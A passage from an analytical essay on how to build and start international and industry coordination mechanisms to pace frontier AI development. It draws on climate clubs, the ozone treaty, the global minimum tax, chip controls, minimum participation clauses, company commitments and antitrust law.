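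Retaliation matters less if the club starts large. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, let outsiders retaliate in a more detailed model of world trade and looked for the highest carbon price that every country would accept. With the European Union and the United States as founders, that price was $53 a ton, which would cut global emissions by 18.6%. Adding China to the founders raised the price to $89 and the cut to 28%, about two-thirds of what the ideal worldwide carbon tax would achieve. Taxing the carbon in imports, without using the threat of tariffs to recruit members, achieved only 3.4% of the possible improvement. But these estimates assume the founders join, and getting the largest emitters to do so may be the hardest step.

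A designer also has to choose the rules and the members together. Bourany (2024) describes a trade-off between a small group that makes deep emissions cuts and a larger group that makes shallower ones, and argues for deciding the carbon tax, the tariff and the membership jointly.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested their theory on 600 students at two German universities, who played in groups of five. In each of 25 rounds, a player handed in a red card to contribute to the public good or a black card to hold back. In the unlinked game, everyone received the benefits of free trade, and a black card always earned a player 3 points more than a red one. In the linked game, players who chose different colours lost the benefits of trading with each other. This created two equilibria, all red and all black, and each player earned 5 points more in the all-red one.

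After five unlinked rounds, the groups voted on whether to link the games for the next five, and they voted again after every five rounds. Under one rule, a single vote for linking linked the games for everybody, and players could still play either card. Under the other, linking needed three or four votes out of five, and anyone who voted for it had to play red. Free trade with each partner was worth 3 points in the "high" version and 1 point in the "low" version.

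| Result | High, one vote | High, binding agreement | Low, one vote | Low, binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that linked after the first vote | 80% | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Groups that linked after the last vote | 80% | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| Red cards in linked groups, last five rounds | 94% | 99% | 72% | 100% |
| Average points in linked groups, last five rounds | 21.7 | 21.6 | 12.4 | 14.0 |
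| Average points in unlinked groups, last five rounds | 17.9 | 18.8 | 9.9 | 10.2 |

When one vote was enough, groups tried linking sooner but often failed to agree on red. In the low version, all 20 groups linked after the first vote and their average payoff fell from 11.3 to 10.8. Across both versions, groups recovered from only three of 18 such failures. Groups that needed a binding agreement took longer to try linking but almost always succeeded once they did. A majority vote without the commitment to play red worked no better than the one-vote rule.

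A government that unilaterally threatens to stop selling chips to any country without approved AI rules is using something close to the one-vote rule. The experiment suggests that this can work if the target has a lot to lose. Otherwise, the likely result is a dispute that leaves both sides worse off and is hard to end. Real disputes could be worse than those in the experiment, where players who chose not to link were certain to keep the benefits of free trade.

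### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the main example of a treaty whose restrictions on outsiders seem to have worked. Governments agreed to it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Parties stopped trading CFCs, and later products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. They also threatened to ban goods made using CFCs, but later judged this impractical. World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade, and every country eventually ratified the treaty.

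*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) used countries' ratification dates to estimate how each government's decision affected the others. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the result as evidence that, because of the trade restrictions, early ratifications led other countries to ratify. Each new party closed another market to countries still outside, which is the effect a negative ω represents.

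Trade restrictions alone did not persuade some poorer countries to join. China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries for the extra cost of giving up CFCs. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if additional developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the joining margin, the fund lowered C for such countries.

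Other accounts attribute the treaty's success to cheap substitutes. In these accounts, American manufacturers had already begun to replace CFCs, so the treaty required little that would not have happened anyway. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) tested this by counting the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 substitute chemicals and comparing the counts with those for similar chemicals unrelated to ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987. After the treaty, patents rose by 400% and articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gave smaller increases, of about 135% and 180%.

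The number of patents for substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed. Dugoua would expect a burst just after the signing if companies had developed substitutes secretly and waited for the treaty before patenting them. The increase was also about as large for chemicals that consumers never encountered, so public pressure on brands probably did not cause it.

Dugoua's evidence counts against the claim that substitutes were ready in 1987. It does not show that the trade restrictions caused the research, because the treaty that introduced them also set a timetable for cutting CFCs. Expected costs mattered too. The first target, a 50% cut by 1998, reflected what the industry thought it could achieve, and governments agreed to a complete phase-out only as substitutes improved. The most plausible reading is that the restrictions brought countries into the treaty, while the modest first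 target and falling costs kept resistance low.

An AI mechanism could benefit from the same process if its rules led companies to develop cheaper safety tests or better ways to protect secrets during inspections. A long pause would be harder to compare with the Montreal Protocol, because refrigerator makers could sell nearly the same product with a different chemical inside, while a developer that gives up building a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell.

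### The global minimum tax

Restrictions are less effective against a country that can retaliate, as governments discovered with the global minimum tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a country taxes them less, the company's home country can collect the difference. If the home country does not, other countries where the company operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

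A tax haven that ignores the agreement therefore no longer saves these companies money. It leaves revenue for other governments to collect, so it is better off raising its own tax to 15%. In the formula for the outside payoff, the rule removes most of R, the value of a location where the rules don't apply.

The United States signed the agreement but never enacted it into law. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American companies. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt those companies, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. In January 2026 the wider group of nearly 150 countries negotiating through the OECD approved a "side-by-side" arrangement along these lines. It exempts companies with American parents from both the home-country charge and the undertaxed profits rule, on the grounds that the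 United States has its own minimum taxes. These companies still owe other countries' minimum taxes on profits earned in those countries.

The restriction changed the behaviour of small countries but not of the largest outsider, the United States, which used its own threat to obtain different terms. A minimum tax can still raise money without the United States, but a frontier AI mechanism that exempted American developers would leave out most of the capacity it was meant to cover.

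### Chips, markets and shared benefits

The closest equivalent to a climate club's tariff may be access to advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would certify whether a country regulates its frontier developers properly. Under an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a chip registry and later add random audits and a record of every transfer.

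Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear materials because fewer companies make them. Between six and 59 manufacturers produce each of the items that nuclear exporters restrict, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Belfield also assumes that frontier models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power, and accepts that the proposal would be much less compelling if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread a training run across many small sites.

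Losing access to chips lowers w, a developer's chance of winning the race from outside. In the numerical example, halving w from 0.40 to 0.20 lowers the outside payoff from 0.30 to 0.12 and the coverage threshold from 0.735 to 0.51. But a developer with fewer chips also adds less to the risk of catastrophe, so staying out is less dangerous for it. If that added risk also falls from 10% to 5%, the outside payoff is 0.21 and the threshold is 0.62. Chip restrictions may therefore do more to make outsiders less dangerous than to make them join.

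Ho and colleagues point to existing American, Japanese and Dutch controls on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. To use these as an incentive, the three governments would have to offer to lift them if China joined. They might refuse, since China would keep the chips if it later withdrew.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025, combines most of these rewards and restrictions. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to join could face economic sanctions, visa bans, and controls on chips and chipmaking inputs. The coalition would disrupt a project to build superintelligence if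 necessary.

Rewards for members and restrictions on outsiders would give a third country strong reasons to join. They explain much less well why the United States and China would join, because nobody else could impose comparable restrictions on both of them. These two would have to join because they feared the race itself, or because each had something the other wanted.

Members could also refuse to let outsiders sell AI services in their markets, which would lower R. If R falls from 0.10 to −0.10 in the numerical example, the outside payoff drops to 0.12, the same result as halving the chance of winning. Doing both lowers the payoff to −0.06 and the threshold to about 0.28, assuming the risk of catastrophe stays the same. Enforcement would be harder than for physical goods, because customers can reach a foreign model over the internet or download one. Banning products made with the help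 of an outsider's model would be harder still, for the same reason that the parties to the ozone treaty gave up on banning goods made with CFCs.

Rewards tend to appeal most to countries that contribute least to coverage. Ho and colleagues speculate that sharing access to frontier AI and its benefits could encourage countries to join. A country with no frontier developer would gain a lot and give up little, while a leading developer already has the best models and would be asked to share them. Ho and colleagues also point out that models useful for development can be useful for weapons, and that some countries lack the computing power, internet access or trained people to benefit from them.

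Such countries can still matter because they may host data centres, buy AI services or take in a developer trying to escape the rules. If they join, companies elsewhere gain less from staying outside the mechanism, even though its coverage of frontier capacity hardly changes.

### Compulsion by a government

Governments have more power over companies on their own territory than a club has over a foreign state. Belfield suggests that a government could let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if the company accepts oversight. A company that refused would not have enough chips for a frontier training run.

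The US government showed in June 2026 that it could act quickly. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

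A government with this power could make membership a condition of doing business. Suppose a developer that refuses to join can neither train nor sell frontier models. Its chance of winning, its sales and the risk it adds all fall to zero, and so does its outside payoff. In the numerical example, the coverage threshold falls back from 0.735 to 0.360. The real threshold would probably be below 0.360, because the value of membership would include the profits of staying in business, which raises V₀.

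The June episode is strong evidence that a state can remove the outside payoff of a developer under its jurisdiction, at least for a time. It provides little evidence about whether a state would do so to carry out an international agreement, because the restrictions lasted less than three weeks and the government imposed them for its own purposes. Taking a model away from customers cuts off revenue but does not necessarily stop work on the next model.

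When a government can compel its companies, whether they join depends on whether the government itself gains more from joining than from staying out. If the government would lose by joining, its companies may have trouble joining even when they want to. Other members would also want evidence that domestic law, and not just the current administration, backs the promise.

### Rival chips and rival blocs

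A threat works best when carrying it out does not hurt the countries that make it. Nordhaus chose small tariffs partly for this reason, since they benefit the country that imposes them as long as nobody retaliates. European sanctions on Russian energy companies, by contrast, were likely to raise energy prices in Europe. Chip restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, because their chip makers lose sales. Excluding an outsider's model would hurt members' businesses too, especially if it was the best model available. Members could instead tax outsiders' AI services, which would raise money and be easier to keep up for years but would put less pressure on the outsider.

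Restrictions also encourage the target to find another supplier. Dugoua found that companies that expected to lose access to CFCs developed substitutes, which was what the treaty's supporters wanted. A country that expects to lose access to foreign chips has a similar incentive to develop its own, but having its own chips would make it easier to stay outside the mechanism.

Suppose chip restrictions lower a developer's outside payoff from 0.30 to 0.10. At a coverage of 0.60, its joining margin rises to 0.092, so it joins. If rival suppliers then remove a fifth of the restrictions' remaining effect each year, the margin turns negative before the end of the third year. Chip restrictions may therefore be more useful for starting a mechanism than for sustaining one. By the time they wear off, the mechanism would need enough members, or enough trust in its inspectors, to be worth belonging to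 without them.

Outsiders might also form a bloc. Nordhaus's main model cannot show this, because countries in it can only join or refuse a single climate treaty. In the same paper's simpler theory, where countries can form several coalitions and nobody imposes tariffs, ten identical countries end up in five pairs. Barrett and Dannenberg's model lets outsiders keep trading freely with one another, so each new outsider makes staying out more attractive to the rest.

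A US-led mechanism that denied chips to everyone else could push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Two blocs could then continue to race even if every developer belonged to a mechanism. Belfield also proposes a joint frontier project for the United States and its allies, which leaves agreements with adversaries to its final phase. That order makes the project easier to start, but by then adversaries may have invested heavily in alternatives. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found that China's membership raised the achievable carbon price by more than two-thirds, which supports including the likely leader of a rival bloc as a founder.

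Such pressure also raises a question of legitimacy. Nordhaus warned that linking climate policy to trade could damage a trading system that took decades to build, and he wanted governments to amend trade law openly rather than look for exceptions in it. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) instead proposes a club that would comply with existing World Trade Organization rules and could start immediately. Each country could choose its own way to achieve comparable cuts in emissions.

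The burden of a club can also fall on countries with little influence over its terms. South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on carbon, joined in only 45% of the versions of Nordhaus's model that included a tariff, compared with 83% for the European Union. It had to choose between expensive emission cuts and expensive trade penalties. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rose. The ozone treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its targets and paid for the transition. An AI mechanism could similarly pay for inspectors and safety testing in countries that cannot afford them, but allowing a country to delay would be much riskier if it could host a frontier training run.

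## Getting enough developers to join together

A mechanism can fail to attract its first member even if joining would be worthwhile once it is large. The five developers from the coverage example, A to E, hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of frontier capacity. Suppose inspectors can verify all of this capacity, each developer bears the usual burden of 0.2876 from compliance costs and false sanctions, and staying outside is worth zero.

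If all five developers join, coverage is 1, and each gets a benefit of 0.80 at a cost of 0.2876, for a net gain of about 0.512. None of them wants to leave, so this is an equilibrium. But if A joins when nobody else has, coverage rises only to 0.30. Membership is then worth 0.24 to A, so A loses about 0.048 overall. Any other developer would lose more by joining first, because it would add less coverage. With the same developers, rules and costs, "nobody joins" is therefore also an equilibrium.

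No partial group is stable, because every outsider gains by joining if the members cover more than 0.3595 of the frontier, and every member gains by leaving if they cover less. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* considers a single developer and takes coverage as given, so it cannot show the problem of getting enough developers to join at the start.

### What a developer has to believe

When a developer joins, its own capacity counts toward the coverage threshold, so the others need to supply only the rest. The last column of the next table shows how likely each rival must be to join before the developer would find it worthwhile to join too, assuming all rivals are equally likely to join.

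| Developer | Share of capacity | Margin if it joins alone | Coverage it needs from others | Chance of each rival joining that it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | −0.048 | 0.06 | 9% |
| B | 25% | −0.088 | 0.11 | 15% |
| C | 20% | −0.128 | 0.16 | 20% |
| D | 15% | −0.168 | 0.21 | 25% |
| E | 10% | −0.208 | 0.26 | 29% |

A mechanism can stall at its first member if developers forget to count their own share toward coverage when deciding whether to join. If A has joined and the other four consider only the current coverage of 0.30, they all decline, even though any of them would gain by joining. A would then leave.

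In the table, developers need little confidence that their rivals will join. A should join even if it thinks each rival is 90% likely to refuse. Getting enough developers to join is much harder when they have a good outside option. If every developer's outside payoff is 0.30, the threshold is 0.735, and A should join only if it thinks each rival is at least 62% likely to join. For E, the minimum is 71%.

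Each developer also knows that its rivals are making the same calculation, so a rumour that others are hesitating can alone make it hesitate. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), Thomas Schelling described a seminar that dies because too few people come, although many would have kept coming if the others had. He borrowed the term "critical mass" from nuclear physics for the attendance such a seminar needs to survive.

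Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains why such outcomes are hard to predict from people's attitudes. In its best-known example, one person in a crowd of 100 will start a riot alone, another will join if one person is rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one rioter before joining needed two instead, only one person would riot, although the two crowds are almost identical.

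The five developers can be just as sensitive to small differences. If security advice or some other service makes membership worth an extra 0.05 regardless of coverage, A gains 0.002 by joining alone, and the others then follow. If the service is worth only 0.04, A would lose 0.008 by joining first, so unless it expects others to join, it stays out and the mechanism never starts. Someone who interviewed the developers beforehand would hardly notice the difference between the two cases.

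### Whom to pay first

A sponsor, such as a government or a foundation, can remove the bad equilibrium by paying one developer to join. If it pays developer A slightly more than 0.048, A gains by joining even if nobody else does. Once A is certain to join, each of the others gains by joining too. Full membership is then the only equilibrium, and the sponsor has paid less than a tenth of what one member gains from it.

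Ilya Segal worked out the general theory of such offers in *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) and *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities* (2003). In the second paper, one party makes offers to several others, whose decisions affect one another. If each is more willing to accept when others accept, but the party making the offers cannot rely on them to expect one another to accept, its cheapest plan is to "divide and conquer". It puts the others in an order and offers each just enough to accept if it expects everyone earlier in the order to accept and everyone later to refuse.

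The order makes a large difference to the cost.

| Order of recruitment | Cost if every outside payoff is zero | Cost if A's outside payoff is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then the others | 0.048 | 0.348 |
| B, then C, D, E and A | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| E, then D, C, B and A | 0.295 | 0.295 |

Starting with the smallest developer, E, is expensive because the sponsor has to pay two developers to join. E needs 0.208 to offset its loss from joining alone, and D needs 0.088 because coverage is still only 0.25 after it joins. C then joins without payment. Small developers may be easier to persuade politically, but their joining gives other developers little reason to follow.

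If A could get 0.30 by staying outside the mechanism, the sponsor would have to compensate it for that as well as for its loss from going first, so B would be the better developer to pay to join first. Once B is paid 0.088, C gains by joining, then D, then E. Coverage is then 0.70, and A joins too because completing the coverage gives it 0.512, more than the 0.30 it could get outside. A designer who insists on signing up the market leader first could therefore pay four times as much as necessary.

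The sponsor might not have to pay anything, because it could promise to compensate A only if the others stay out. A would then join because it cannot lose, and the others would join because A has. In 1998, Alexander Tabarrok proposed a similar device for public goods, the "dominant assurance contract", in which an organiser pays a bonus to those who pledged if too few people pledge. For A to believe the promise, the sponsor must have enough money to keep it.

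These costs depend on two assumptions that favour the mechanism. The first is that value grows linearly. On the S-shaped curve from the basic model, A would lose 0.229 by joining alone, almost five times as much. The second is that a developer gains as much from coverage of its own capacity as from coverage of a rival's. If it gains only from coverage of rivals, A would bear the full burden of 0.288 as the sole member, and the next developer to join would still need 0.048. The total would then be 0.335, seven times the original figure.

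Developers who know that the sponsor will pay somebody to join may also wait for an offer. B has no reason to volunteer if it might get 0.088 for waiting, and developers who get nothing may resent the one that was paid. A short deadline would limit the waiting. A benefit open to any founder would too, but the sponsor would then pay more than Segal's minimum.

### Clauses that wait for enough members

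A minimum participation clause solves the problem without a sponsor. Developers can sign, but the rules don't take effect until enough of them have signed. If the threshold is a coverage of 0.40, a developer that signs alone loses nothing, and if enough others sign, it gains at least 0.032.

But a developer also gains nothing by signing alone, so it has no reason to sign if it expects no one else to. Even a small drawback, such as a hard fight over ratification or the embarrassment of a failed initiative, is enough to restore the equilibrium in which nobody signs. Still, the sponsor now has to offset only the drawbacks of signing, which are probably far smaller than those of following the rules alone.

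The designer still has to choose the minimum. Suppose each of the five developers is 90% likely to sign, and would fail to sign only for reasons unrelated to the mechanism, such as a change of leadership.

| Minimum coverage | Chance that the rules take effect | Who can block them alone | Smallest gain to a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 99.6% | Nobody | 0.032 |
| 0.70 | 93% | Nobody | 0.272 |
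| 0.75 | 86% | A | 0.312 |
| 1.00 | 59% | Any of the five | 0.512 |

Raising the minimum from 0.70 to 0.75 adds little to members' guaranteed gain, but it gives A a veto, because the other four together cover exactly 0.70. A could then demand concessions in exchange for signing.

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change would take effect 30 days after at least 55 parties had joined, provided they accounted for at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. China, the largest emitter, produced about a fifth of the total, so no country could block the agreement alone. It took effect in November 2016, less than 11 months after governments adopted it.

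The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead named 44 states with nuclear reactors and required all of them to ratify before it could take effect. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign. The United States and China signed but did not ratify, and by the end of 2023, after Russia had withdrawn its ratification, nine of the 44 had not ratified or were no longer parties. Requiring so many named states would have been risky even if all of them had wanted to join. If each had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been only 41%.

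The negotiators chose the list because a test ban is worth much less to a nuclear power if its rivals can keep testing. A rule like the one in Paris might have brought into force a treaty that its most important members would soon have wanted to leave. The long wait has been of some use, since the organisation preparing for the treaty has built most of the planned network of monitoring stations. An AI mechanism could use a similar waiting period to register chips and test its inspection methods.

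A percentage rule can also create vetoes. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, needed ratification by countries responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia about 17%. After the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

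A high minimum is most useful where outsiders can free-ride. In the ten-country pollution game, a country gains by staying out of the full treaty only if the other nine go ahead without it. If the treaty requires all ten, a country that refuses gets 3,800 instead of 20,000, so it signs. But the threat to abandon the treaty unless all ten sign may not be credible. If one country refuses, the other nine get 3,800 each if they abandon the treaty and 16,600 each if they rewrite it to go ahead without the tenth. A country that expects them to rewrite the treaty will refuse to sign.

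People sometimes carry out such threats anyway, as the players in the Amsterdam experiment did when they voted down organisations of three. Governments and companies may be less willing than students in a laboratory to give up a large gain just because a rival would gain more.

If a clause for frontier AI copied the Paris percentage, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a third American company could bring the rules into force without any Chinese developer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone used 54% of the compute of the five largest American laboratories at the end of 2025. A clause could require the participation of both the United States and China as well as a share of capacity, which would give those two governments a veto without giving one to every company. It should also count only verified capacity, because otherwise the rules could take effect at a level of participation where each member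 would do better outside.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can write its own minimum participation clause by promising to show restraint if others do. If A promises to join after B has joined, and B promises to join after A has, neither will ever join. They can avoid this deadlock by each signing a promise that takes effect once the signatories together hold 40% of frontier capacity. If A and B together hold that share, both are bound as soon as the second one signs.

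In September 2026, the heads of the leading companies moved some way towards such promises but made none that took effect automatically. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic unconditionally to only the first of the plan's three steps, embedded evaluators. The other two steps depend on what others do.

*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reported the replies to the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said his company would give evaluators the same employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" and repeated an earlier suggestion that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind connected the essay to a proposed industry-wide standards body, which would test frontier models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

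OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators is the clearest case of one company matching another, but it is also the least demanding of the three steps. No company said in its reply how much it would slow down if the others did the same. The replies may have made each company more optimistic that its rivals would cooperate, which matters in an assurance game, but they did not change what any company would gain by racing ahead.

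The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), gives a rough idea of how far one company will go alone. It proposed "speed limits" to stop AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement, and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the proposed law would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days. The company also delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, while continuing smaller-scale research.

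A company that thinks everyone should wait 60 days but tries 14 by itself is behaving as the model predicts, since a longer wait hurts it more when its rivals don't wait. There are other explanations for the gap. The 14-day wait is a first test of an unfamiliar procedure, and the company might lengthen it. The six-week delay is also partly for Anthropic's own benefit, because it gives the company time to protect its model weights better.

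Amodei thinks a company that adopts a practice first can lead others to adopt it without any agreement. In this "race to the top", Anthropic adopts a practice, and recruits who chose the company because of it tell the firms they turned down why. Amodei writes that other companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. In terms of the joining margin, the first company makes the practice more valuable to the others by changing what engineers expect of an employer. This could work well for evaluators or published risk reports, but it is less likely to work for a long delay, because a company would lose far more by delaying than by missing out on a few recruits.

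The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to influence others, and so it encourages them to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Mowshowitz also found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators the full access the companies promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. If companies do less than they promised even on an unconditional commitment, rivals will discount their conditional ones.

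Mowshowitz's most useful request is that Amodei state more clearly when he would support a pause. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That leaves open whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, which a rival or government trying to assemble a coalition needs to know. If he would, Anthropic is waiting for enough others to join, and a minimum participation clause could bring it in. Otherwise, its joining margin for a pause is negative even at full coverage, and no such clause will help.

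The third of Amodei's steps raises the same question about states. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes this step as four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The column applies the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues and concludes that Amodei's essay assumes a "Subversion" game, in which the leader slows down and the laggard sprints. In that model, whether the laggard pauses depends on its view of the danger, yet the essay devotes three paragraphs to restricting China's chips and one sentence to sharing data about incidents with Beijing. The column may undervalue the chip controls, which could make a sprint less likely to succeed. But it is right that, of the factors in the Chinese government's decision, the plan does least to change its view of the danger.

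Some companies' safety policies also take rivals' conduct into account, usually as a reason to do less. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic reserved a similar right in the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, reasoning that it would then add little to the danger.

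Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when rivals drop theirs make the incentive to do so explicit, and they protect a careful company from paying for safeguards that no longer make the world much safer. They also spread defection, because if one developer drops a safeguard, a second may relax its own, which gives a third more reason to follow. A clause could instead commit a company to stricter safeguards once rivals with a stated share of frontier capacity had adopted them.

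These conditions can influence a rival only if the rival knows about them and can predict when they will apply. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes that developers exchange their "if-then" plans in advance, including how they would turn a warning sign into a decision. A promise to slow down "if risks become severe" gives competitors little to rely on. They would learn more from a plan that specifies a test, the score that triggers action, and the title of the person who decides.

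With so few companies involved, it is reasonable to ask why their leaders do not simply agree. Grace (2026) raises this question in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubting the common view that coordination on AI risk is infeasible and pointing out that several people in the race say themselves that AI is a huge and imminent danger. Grace would be right in the five-developer example, because one meeting at which all five signed would be enough. But real developers may gain more by staying outside, and an agreement between them might be illegal in the United States.

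### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint commitment to slow AI development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing protections, including one for joint research, only partly cover such commitments.

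The antitrust risk depends on how the companies coordinate. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all use one auditor and pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause. According to Lawfare, the voluntary version raises little antitrust concern because a company that pauses on its own has made no agreement.

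The law therefore conflicts with the easiest ways to start a mechanism. A company can lawfully act alone, but then it faces the loss from going first. If it signs a promise that takes effect only when its rivals sign too, it avoids that loss but creates the agreement needed for a Section 1 violation.

The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, and asked to represent all such subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies' leaders formed an illegal pact when they publicly endorsed the essay, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide by itself to slow down,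 but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

Public statements of support are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, and the complaint is only an allegation. Still, the complaint could make executives more careful about saying what they would do if their rivals slowed down, which a conditional commitment has to state.

In the essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI disagreed that a waiver was necessary. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said "everyone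 should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to rules written by a few commercially aligned companies "behind an antitrust waiver".

Other current and former officials doubted the need for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as arguing that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, invited the laboratories to bring it specific concerns. The department was reportedly considering new guidance and already has a procedure for reviewing planned collaborations in advance.

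The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of cooperation. In a 2014 policy statement, the antitrust agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, and the same reasoning would probably cover warnings about a dangerous model. The statement does not settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. The officials' assurances therefore help most with a mechanism's lighter duties and least with a pause.

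Ferguson's suspicion also has a basis in theory. The test for coalition stability came from the study of price-fixing cartels, and companies that slow down together may profit for reasons unrelated to safety. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Anthropic's proposals would burden new companies with costs that only large ones can afford. One way to tell a safety agreement from a cartel is to check whether its restrictions go beyond what the danger requires. A rule that delays models which fail a published test is easier to defend than one that caps everyone's sales or fixes prices.

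But legal uncertainty can discourage cooperation that a court would have allowed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing, information sharing and resource pooling even when they are demonstrably beneficial. In the five-developer example, suppose that lawyers' fees and the risk of damages cost each member 0.05. The threshold rises from 0.360 to 0.422, and A would lose 0.098 by joining alone, twice as much as before. After A joins, B, C and D would still gain by joining next, but E no longer would. At full coverage, the cost would reduce each member's gain by only a tenth, so legal risk can be a serious obstacle to starting a mechanism even if it would hardly matter once the mechanism was established.

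A law that imposes the limits directly avoids most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with each other. Amodei's first essay described regulation of all American frontier companies as the most effective way to pace development, because it also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A treaty carried out through national laws would have the same advantage. Antitrust is mainly an obstacle to mechanisms that companies set up among themselves, which are also the ones that could begin soonest.

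### Deals between two developers at a time

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes arranging cooperation between pairs of laboratories, which would avoid the need for a large founding group. A broker would find pairs that could gain from sharing computing power, data or research results, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the fees on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued for taxing an activity by the harm it does to others.

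Suppose two laboratories could raise their combined value by 10 through a deal. Arranging it themselves would cost 8 in legal work, negotiations and checks on each other, leaving each with a gain of 1. If the broker can do this work at almost no cost and charges a total fee of 4, each gains 3. The laboratories use the broker as long as its fee is less than both the cost of arranging the deal themselves and the value the deal adds.

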